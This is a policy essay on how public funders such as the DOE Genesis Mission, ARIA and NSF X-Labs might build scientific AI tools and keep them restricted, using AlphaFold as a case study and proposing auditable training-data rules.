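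DeepMind has not published what AlphaFold cost. The $50 million figure is a guess that assumes 25 people for four years at $500,000 each per year, including computing. Training the final version took only about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's specialised chips, although earlier experiments must have used far more computing. Even if the true total was five times the guess, the data cost nearly 70 times as much as the model.

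Academic groups also supplied some of the main ideas. They had worked out that two positions in a protein that tend to mutate together across species are probably close to each other in the folded shape, and they had begun to use neural networks to find such pairs. DeepMind entered CASP in 2018 and won. It then largely redesigned the system, and in 2020 its median score was 92.4 out of 100. Many biologists considered predictions at that level comparable to experiments.

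University groups had the same data and had been trying for decades, but they lacked a full-time team of scientists and software engineers who worked on one system, had plenty of computing power and did not need separate papers for their careers. This is almost exactly the argument for focused research organizations (FROs), and the guessed budget is at the top of the usual range for an FRO.

A well-supported academic laboratory was able to follow DeepMind within months. In July 2021 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold's accuracy. Baker had been supported as an HHMI investigator since 2000. His group had also seen DeepMind's outline of its method, so it did not have to make the same discoveries.

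AlphaFold is evidence for both patient public funding and focused teams, because neither could have replaced the other. In 1990, an FRO with $50 million could have paid for only 500 structures at the average cost, far too few. Another 30 years of grants to separate laboratories might have produced a larger archive without producing AlphaFold.

AlphaFold is only one success, however, and protein structures were unusually good material for AI. They share a standard format, researchers had to deposit them, and CASP provided a fair test of prediction methods. Many other public archives have not led to a comparable success. Relying on a company for the last step also means accepting its terms. Google DeepMind withheld the code when it published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. It released the code and the trained model six months later, but barred commercial use of the model.

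### The Genesis Mission

The US Department of Energy is now trying to combine all these ingredients in one programme, the Genesis Mission. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, with the aim of doubling American scientific productivity within a decade. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, leads it, and the national laboratories are at its centre.

The mission has three main parts. A list of national challenges, which has grown from 26 to 33, sets the research goals. A shared platform is meant to connect datasets, AI models, supercomputers and automated laboratories. A consortium set up in February 2026 brings in companies.

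In December 2025 the department awarded $320 million for AI projects, largely at national laboratories. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that this included $30 million for Argonne National Laboratory to work on scientific AI models. A $293 million call for research teams followed in March 2026 and drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks.

Universities lead most of the projects funded through that call, so Genesis is less of a laboratory programme than it first appears. Of the 278 awards listed in the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026), universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The largest is a $60 million, three-year project on nuclear energy. In October the department added 12 larger "Phase II" awards worth $159 million and six small ones.

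Genesis has borrowed some practices from the ARPA-style agencies. Teams with a small Phase I award can compete for Phase II money, and the Department of Energy's call for applications, *The Genesis Mission*, sets a deadline of 17 December 2026. This lets the department drop weak projects, if the first few months of work show which ones are weak. The Office of Science, which runs most of the department's basic research, has also started a "Golden Ticket" pilot that gives reviewers more freedom to back risky ideas, according to the department's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026). ARPA-E's directors have long had similar freedom, with no clear loss in results.

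### Where the money comes from

The largest figure attached to Genesis is private money. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported commitments from 11 companies, led by Nvidia with $1 billion, AMD with $500 million and OpenAI with $200 million. The total is almost ten times the roughly $250 million from the department's own budget that Gil announced in July for research awards. The two figures are not really comparable, because much of the companies' contribution consists of tools and credits, which cost them less to supply than the list price. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) cites Google's $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits as an example.

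The department's share also comes mainly from existing sources, namely regular annual appropriations and funds that laboratories can spend at their own discretion, according to IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*. This has worried scientists in other fields. The department reorganised in late 2025, and Gil took charge of the Office of Science and four other offices, including a new one for AI and quantum technology (McKenzie 2025, *FYI science policy briefs*). The journalist Adrian Cho reported fears that the Office of Science, which has a budget of $8.2 billion, would shrink to running whatever research was left over. Gil disputes reports that the office is diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

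The wider budget makes the concern reasonable even if Gil is right about the office's own funds. The White House pledged $5 billion for AI in science in July 2026, while its senior science adviser told Congress that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). AlphaFold was trained on data from decades of experiments that had nothing to do with AI. A government that paid for models by cutting experiments would draw on such data without adding to it.

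### What Genesis has produced so far

*The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2026) highlights 297 research projects, 369 participating institutions, $2.5 billion in partner commitments, and Lux, an AI supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory brought online in under a year. These milestones are all inputs to research, but the department chose most of the research teams only in July, so it would be unfair to expect discoveries yet.

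Some of the projects have goals that an outsider could check. GridFM 2.0, which Brookhaven leads, is meant to simulate up to a billion scenarios for the electricity grid in 24 hours. A team led by the University of California San Diego will expand the database of known RNA structures fivefold for training AI, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). RNA shapes are much harder to predict than protein shapes, partly because researchers have measured far fewer RNA structures. The Protein Data Bank provided similar training data for proteins on a larger scale, although it wasn't created for that purpose.

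The overall goal is much harder to check. Doubling productivity in ten years requires growth of about 7.2% a year, but it is unclear how productivity would be measured. If the measure were the number of papers, AI could double it by writing more of them. The department has started a metascience initiative (research into how science works) to support the goal. ARPA-E's GRIDS programme, by contrast, had a numerical target before it chose any teams.

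Genesis is also a mixed case for restriction. The RNA database and most measurements from accelerators and microscopes are good inputs for a system restricted by training. But award winners also get access to AI agents and advanced models from the industry partners. Many teams will find it cheapest to start from one of these models, and the resulting tools will be restricted only by use.

### What national laboratories do well and badly

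A national laboratory can offer resources that no focused research organization could buy. The US Department of Energy's laboratories run x-ray sources, particle accelerators and some of the world's fastest computers, and outside scientists can apply to use them. Several laboratories also handle classified work, so they already have the guards, vetted staff and isolated networks that a dangerous biological or chemical model might need. ARIA's plan for Safeguarded AI would have required a new nonprofit to set up much of this from nothing.

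Laboratories can also plan further ahead. Slides from the Department of Energy (2026) show successive supercomputers at three computing centres on a timeline that runs to 2033. A five-year FRO opened today would close two years before that timeline ends.

National laboratories' weaknesses come largely from the same permanence. DARPA has no laboratories of its own and funds only outside teams, so it has no research staff to reassign when a programme ends. A laboratory that ends a project still has the staff and the building, which makes it tempting to redefine the project instead. Laboratories do sometimes close a major machine, which is much easier than closing the institution. Fermilab shut down the Tevatron, then its main particle collider, in 2011, after a European machine had overtaken it, but the laboratory survived and moved its people to other experiments.

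A related problem is that a laboratory's goals are diffuse, because it answers to several offices of the department, to Congress and to thousands of outside users, who all want different things. An FRO has one aim, and people who don't share it can work elsewhere.

The complaint that national laboratories hire slowly is only partly fair. Universities and companies run all but one of the Department of Energy's 17 laboratories under contract, so most of the staff are not civil servants and the usual federal hiring rules do not apply to them. Security clearances can still take months, though, and neither laboratories nor FROs can match what AI companies pay.

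### Matching institutions to jobs

These differences suggest a rough division of labour for building a scientific AI tool.

| Job | Best default | Why | Main reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a new method | Long, flexible investigator grants | Nobody can set useful milestones yet | Many recent AI methods came from companies with more engineers and computing power |
| Build a dataset or instrument once | FRO | The parts have to fit together, and the work has a natural end | The best example, the Protein Data Bank, grew without a plan |
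| Train and test a model against a known target | ARPA-style programme | Several teams can compete on the same test | A contest may achieve the same for much less |
| Maintain a shared resource for decades | National laboratory or similar permanent body | Users need it to outlast any single project | A permanent host may lose interest |

HHMI's results are the main reason to leave the development of new methods to investigators. But those investigators worked in biology, where a laboratory of 10 or 20 people could test most ideas, so their success may not carry over to AI. The transformer design behind chatbots came from Google, and a professor with two students could not have tested it at scale. Access to national laboratory supercomputers would help, and is one of the more useful things Genesis could give grant holders, but they would still need engineers. For a broad scientific reasoner,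 the best arrangement may be an HHMI-style appointment with a larger budget and a few permanent programmers.

The Protein Data Bank is a precedent that counts against using FROs to build datasets. Its contributors chose proteins for their own reasons over half a century, which made the collection uneven but very broad. A single team in 1975 would have had to decide what was worth measuring, and could easily have chosen badly. An FRO is the better choice when people already know which measurement they need and the obstacle is its cost. If they do not know, it may be wiser to fund many laboratories and require them to use a common format and deposit their data. The deposit requirement is cheap and was probably the archive's most important rule.

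For the third job, if strong teams already have money, a funder should first consider paying only for a test of their models on unseen problems. CASP attracted DeepMind and most of the leading academic groups without large awards, by publishing sequences, collecting predictions and announcing who had done best. An ARPA-style programme also looks strong for this job, because a model's score on unseen problems is the kind of early result that predicts later ones. It is worth its cost when teams lack money, or when they would not otherwise accept a condition such as training only on scientific data. No company has a commercial reason to enter a contest under that rule, so restricted scientific AI probably does need the programme.

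The table is most open to challenge on upkeep. The Protein Data Bank started at a national laboratory, but in 1998 its government funders held a competition to manage it and chose the consortium led by Rutgers. The archive has since thrived on renewable grants. It lasted because funders kept renewing their support and users would have protested loudly if they had stopped. A laboratory whose priorities follow the administration, as the department's now do, might be less dependable than a university with a five-year grant and many users. Still, somebody must hold the data between grants, and a laboratory with its own computers and storage is a safer place for a resource that does not yet have many users.

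Upkeep at $7 million a year comes to $350 million over fifty years, about 2% of the estimated cost of the structures in the archive.

### Passing work from one institution to another

If each institution suits a different job, a tool has to move between institutions several times. AlphaFold did this without anyone planning it: academics measured the protein structures, a national laboratory and then a university consortium stored them, a company trained the model, and an intergovernmental institute now hosts the predictions. The chemistry planner ASKCOS went through fewer institutions, moving from a DARPA programme to a university supported by companies.

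A planned sequence of projects could be much faster than the one that led to AlphaFold, which took 50 years. For example, investigators might need five years to find a cheap way to measure how strongly molecules bind to proteins, an FRO five more to collect the data, and an ARPA programme another three to train and compare models. If each stage started only after the previous one ended, the best model would arrive in year 13, and general-purpose AI would have changed greatly by then.

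The stages can overlap. If the model teams start two years after the FRO does, they can practise on early data and finish in year ten, when the dataset is complete. They can also report where their models fail, so that the FRO measures the molecules that would help most. Running the stages strictly in sequence loses this feedback and may produce a final dataset that nobody can train on. The overlap costs money, because the model teams will spend their first year on data that may turn out to be wrong.

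Tools also get lost in handovers. The receiving institution has to want the tool, have a budget for it and employ people who understand it, all at the moment the sender's money runs out. The Safeguarded AI software, for example, lost its planned maintainer when ARIA cancelled an award. A funder can reduce this risk by naming the recipient before the work begins, paying for a year in which both institutions run the tool, and moving a few of the original staff with it.

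When different organizations build the dataset, train the model and host it, companies are often the best at training but have the least reason to pass on the result. A funder could ask companies that train on a new public dataset to give the trained model, or at least its predictions, to a public host, but it would have to ask before releasing the data. The Protein Data Bank was already free to everyone when DeepMind began, so the archive's funders had no such bargaining power, and DeepMind shared its predictions voluntarily. Closing the archive would still have been a mistake, because free access also let Baker's group catch up.

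## Can a funder keep a scientific AI tool restricted?

A funder can control what a team trains while it is paying the team, but has much less control after the team has released or sold the tool. Neither ARIA nor NSF forbids models of people in its published terms for the programmes discussed here, but both use terms that a funder could adapt to forbid them. A funder can set limits at eight points.

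| Point of control | What it can limit | How long it lasts | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | Which projects can win money | Until the agency rewrites the programme | The programme manager |
| Training data | What the model can learn | Until someone trains the model further | The funder, through an auditor who can see the data |
| Base model | Whether the model starts out with information about people | Until someone trains the model further | The funder, through the same audit |
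| Contract | How the team spends the money and what it delivers | Mostly the funding period | The funder |
| Nonprofit charter | What the organisation is for | Until someone lawfully changes it | The board and, for a charity, a regulator |
| Licence | What users may do with the tool | As long as the copyright lasts | The copyright owner |
| Release decision | Who can get a copy of the model | Until a copy becomes public | Whoever holds the model |
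| Agreement with a successor | What the next owner may do | As long as its terms provide | The previous owner or a named third party |

The limits on training data and the base model last longest because they don't depend on anyone keeping a promise. A protein model never trained on human writing still lacks that information after the contract ends and the founders leave. Someone could train it further on human writing but would have little reason to, because a small protein model is hardly a better starting point for a chatbot than an untrained network.

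A broad scientific reasoner would need more protection. Its general problem-solving ability might carry over to other subjects, so a company could train it on human writing and get a strong general-purpose model for much less than the usual cost. Users can also connect a restricted model to a chatbot that uses it as a tool. This leaves the scientific model unchanged, but the combined system is no longer restricted.

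### What ARIA's standard grant controls

ARIA's *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024) is the agency's template for universities and other recipients that do not sell goods or services. It does not limit the fields in which people may use the results, but ARIA could use its schedule of activities to limit training. Recipients may spend the grant only on the activities in that schedule, and need ARIA's written agreement to change them. ARIA could describe the activity as training a model only on listed datasets. If a team then used other data, ARIA could suspend, reduce or end the grant, usually after giving the team a chance to correct the problem.

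ARIA can audit a recipient's compliance for up to seven years after the funding ends, but its limit on activities covers only what the recipient does with ARIA's money. The recipient owns the results, and the standard conditions do not stop it from retraining the model a year later with someone else's money.

The longest-lasting duties are commercial. Recipients should try to exploit their results commercially where they can. They may sell the intellectual property abroad without ARIA's consent, but they must collect an extra 25% of the price for ARIA. Any buyer must accept the same duties. A funder could add a ban on training with data about people to these duties, and the ban would then apply to each later buyer.

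The penalty for breaking such a ban might still be too small to deter a team. ARIA's template caps each side's liability at the size of the grant, with exceptions such as fraud. Suppose a team receives £2 million, and a company later offers it £20 million for a version of the model with human writing added. Even if ARIA won the maximum damages, the team would be £18 million better off. A court might order the team to stop, but only if ARIA learned of the deal in time.

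A restriction in the contract also depends on ARIA continuing to want it. Recipients cannot unreasonably refuse changes that ARIA requests, so a new programme director could ask a team to drop the restriction. In ARIA's grant for *Marine cloud brightening in a complex world*, for example, the programme director is also the grant manager, the recipient's day-to-day contact. Under that arrangement, a new director would also take over enforcing any restriction.

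### What an X-Labs contract controls

NSF has more leverage over its X-Labs teams during the award because it pays only for milestones it has accepted. If a $5 million payment depended on a clean data audit, the team would have a reason to keep good records. NSF may transfer the contract to a new host organisation without a new competition if the mission, milestones and key staff stay largely the same, so a limit in the team's mission statement could survive the move.

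However, NSF's independence rules make it harder to give another organization the power to enforce the restriction. An X-Lab must own and control its intellectual property, and it may not share a board with a parent institution. These rules protect a team from a university that wants to divert its work, but they also prevent a parent from vetoing a harmful licence. Convergent Research sits on the boards of its FROs, but it might not be able to do the same for an X-Lab.

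NSF sets some firm rules for X-Labs, but none for training data. Citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea cannot serve as an X-Lab's key staff, and NSF may require certificates of compliance with its security rules at the start and every year afterwards. Each team must also write a data plan of up to two pages, but the plan covers how the team will share data, not where the data came from. NSF could ask for more, since it negotiates terms with each team, according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*.

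### The nonprofit that ARIA never funded

ARIA's most ambitious attempt to control a funded AI developer was its plan for an £18 million nonprofit within the Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA expected the nonprofit to develop AI capabilities with "substantial misuse risks", so the agency put heavy weight on governance. Applicants had up to 40 pages for questions about the organisation and 10 for technical ones, and ARIA warned that it might fund nobody.

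ARIA did not allow for-profit companies or universities to receive the award directly, because it did not expect them to meet its governance and security standards. They could instead set up an affiliated nonprofit with a separate board and legal structure. ARIA's call for the award allowed the affiliate to share branding with its parent, take its money and sign licensing agreements with it. Legal separation would have helped, but a parent that supplied most of the money or computing power could still have put heavy pressure on the affiliate's board.

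The board's sole mission would have been to ensure that decisions about developing and releasing AI were "in service of humanity and society at large". This would not have confined the board to a particular field, and a board with that mission could sincerely conclude that humanity would benefit from a more general model. The charter of an organisation for restricted scientific AI would therefore have to state what the organisation will not build.

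The nonprofit also needed a process for reviewing releases, including papers, online access, commercial licences and the trained model. Another group of teams in the programme would have tested that process for weaknesses. Security had to be strong enough to prevent leaks of the model or important technical ideas, since nobody can reverse a leak.

ARIA asked applicants how they would stop the technology from leaving the nonprofit through a restructuring, a spin-off or an exclusive licence, and how they would make features such as nonprofit status "as far as possible, immutable". It did not set fixed rules on intellectual property. Under UK law, a charity generally needs the regulator's consent to change its purposes. A community interest company, another form ARIA suggested, cannot simply give its assets to private owners, but it can sell them at full market value, so a private company could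 still buy the model.

Finally, applicants had to plan for independence from ARIA and find at least £3.6 million from other funders, so ARIA would have supplied no more than five-sixths of the total. Outside money would have made the nonprofit less vulnerable to a change in ARIA's priorities, but other funders might have wanted influence in return. Computing costs can put particular pressure on a nonprofit. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015, created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise the money it needed.

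These conditions are a useful checklist for another funder, but nobody has tested them. ARIA abandoned the plan because it expected frontier models to gain the same abilities anyway, so no board ever had to turn down a profitable licence or a rich buyer.

### The pull towards wider use

Public agencies want people to adopt the technology they fund, and they write this aim into their contracts. Under ARIA's 2026 cybersecurity call, teams own the systems they build. If a team takes no steps to deploy or sell a system within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can give the commercial rights to someone else or require the team to release the system openly. NSF requires each X-Lab to have an intellectual property plan for getting its technology adopted and making it widely accessible.

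ARIA has no matching power over a team that spreads its technology too widely, but a funder could write one into its contract. The rights to a restricted model could pass to a named charity if the owner trained the model on data about people. This would deter a sale better than a capped fine, because the owner would lose the model. An FRO would need to name the charity before shutting down, and someone would have to pay the charity to watch for violations.

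Licences offer less protection. ARIA's call for its software tools requires teams to release them under both the MIT and Apache 2 licences, which let anyone use, change and sell the software for almost any purpose. The Lean FRO's proof assistant also uses Apache 2. A funder could instead bar particular uses, as Google DeepMind did when it prohibited commercial use of AlphaFold 3's trained model. The result would not meet the standard definition of open source, which rules out limits on fields of use. Such a licence also deters only users who fear a lawsuit. Once a model is public, its owner can change the terms for future versions but cannot recall the copies people already have.

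There is still a good case for open release. ARIA wants its tools to help parties who may not trust one another check claims about AI systems, and it considers openness critical to building that trust. The same reasoning applies to a claim that a model has never learned about people, because outsiders who can examine the model and its data may find human writing that the developer missed or concealed. Open release also prevents a single owner from capturing the tool, since a company that buys the team cannot withdraw the public copies.

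The best choice depends on what others could do with the model. A small model of battery materials is a good candidate for full release, because scrutiny is valuable and others would gain little by adding human writing to it. For a broad scientific reasoner, a developer could publish the data register, audits and test results but keep the model on a hosted service. Similarly, ARIA's cybersecurity call requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs, which outsiders need to check a safety claim, but does not automatically require them to publish the systems.

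### A narrow tool can still be dangerous

A tool that cannot manipulate anyone, such as the chemistry planner ASKCOS, can still help people cause harm. A protein model might help a malicious biologist design a toxin.

NSF addresses this risk in its X-Labs topic on protein and genome function. According to the University of Colorado Boulder, teams should explain how their approach to biosafety (preventing accidents) and biosecurity (preventing theft and deliberate misuse) fits their mission and first applications. The explanation should include "an assessment of dangerous gain-of-function" and a plan to mitigate unintended consequences. Gain of function means giving an organism or molecule new or stronger abilities. For example, a model that can make a harmless industrial enzyme more stable might also help make a toxin more stable.

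This condition is valuable because it makes teams consider misuse before they build anything. How NSF will enforce it is less clear. The general X-Labs solicitation lists plans that every team must deliver during the planning phase, covering data, intellectual property, research security and governance, but not biosecurity. To tie payment to biosecurity, NSF would have to add a milestone for it. The condition may also conflict with the requirement for wide access, since a team might need to screen its users or withhold its most capable model.

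A funder needs separate rules for two dangers, a model learning from dangerous viruses and a model learning about people from human writing, because removing one kind of data does not remove the other. The Arc Institute, for example, left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data for its genome model, Evo 2. That was a biosecurity measure, separate from the fact that the model was trained on DNA and not on human writing.

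### A rule that an auditor could check

ARIA's standard grant, its Safeguarded AI calls and NSF's general X-Labs solicitation do not ban modelling people. One X-Labs topic encourages work on robots that adapt to people.

A simple ban on "models of people" would be hard to enforce because it could cover a model of the human liver. A better rule would restrict things an auditor can inspect. For a chemistry model, it might have five parts:

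1. The team trains the model only on datasets in a register, which records the source and a digital fingerprint of every file.
2. The model starts from random settings or from another model that meets the same rule.
3. The data contain no conversations, free text, recordings of people or human ratings of the model's answers.
4. The team may use a general-purpose AI to extract data from papers, but only into fixed fields such as temperatures, yields and molecular structures.
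5. Any further training produces a new model, which must pass another audit before the team releases it or receives its next payment.

A digital fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It proves that the registered files are unchanged, but not that the team used only those files. To check for other data, the auditor could require the team to save a copy of the model at regular intervals during training. The auditor would then pick some intervals at random, repeat the training for each one on the registered data, and see whether the result closely matched the next saved copy.

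Suppose training is divided into 1,000 intervals and the team secretly used forbidden data in 5% of them. If the auditor repeats 60 intervals, the chance of catching at least one violation is about 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95%. The check would use about 6% as much computing as the final training run. If the team cheated in only 1% of intervals, the chance would fall to about 45%, so a small amount of forbidden data could still escape notice.

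The auditor should also test the finished model, because the model might infer something about people from permitted data. One test would use pairs of designs that perform equally well, where human reviewers approved one and rejected the other. The auditor would train a simple classifier to predict the reviewers' choice from the model's internal representations, then try it on new pairs. If those representations held no information about reviewers' preferences, the classifier should be right about half the time.

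The test is much more reliable with more pairs. Suppose a model fails if the classifier is right more than 55% of the time. With 1,000 new pairs, a model with no relevant information would fail by chance less than once in 1,000 tests, and a model that let the classifier reach 60% accuracy would pass about as rarely. With 100 pairs, the first model would fail about 14% of the time and the second would pass about 18%.

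A model could fail the test without being dangerous, because reviewers may prefer familiar reactions and a chemistry model can learn from published data which reactions are common. The auditor would need to check whether simple scientific features predicted the reviewers' choices equally well. A model could also pass while holding information about people that the classifier missed. The data rules should therefore come first, with the test as a second check.

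ARIA already requires grant recipients to hire an independent accountant to certify their spending, and lets them charge the cost to the grant. A data auditor could be hired and paid the same way. The funder should publish the rule before teams apply, because a team that has already built its system on a general-purpose model would have to start again to comply.
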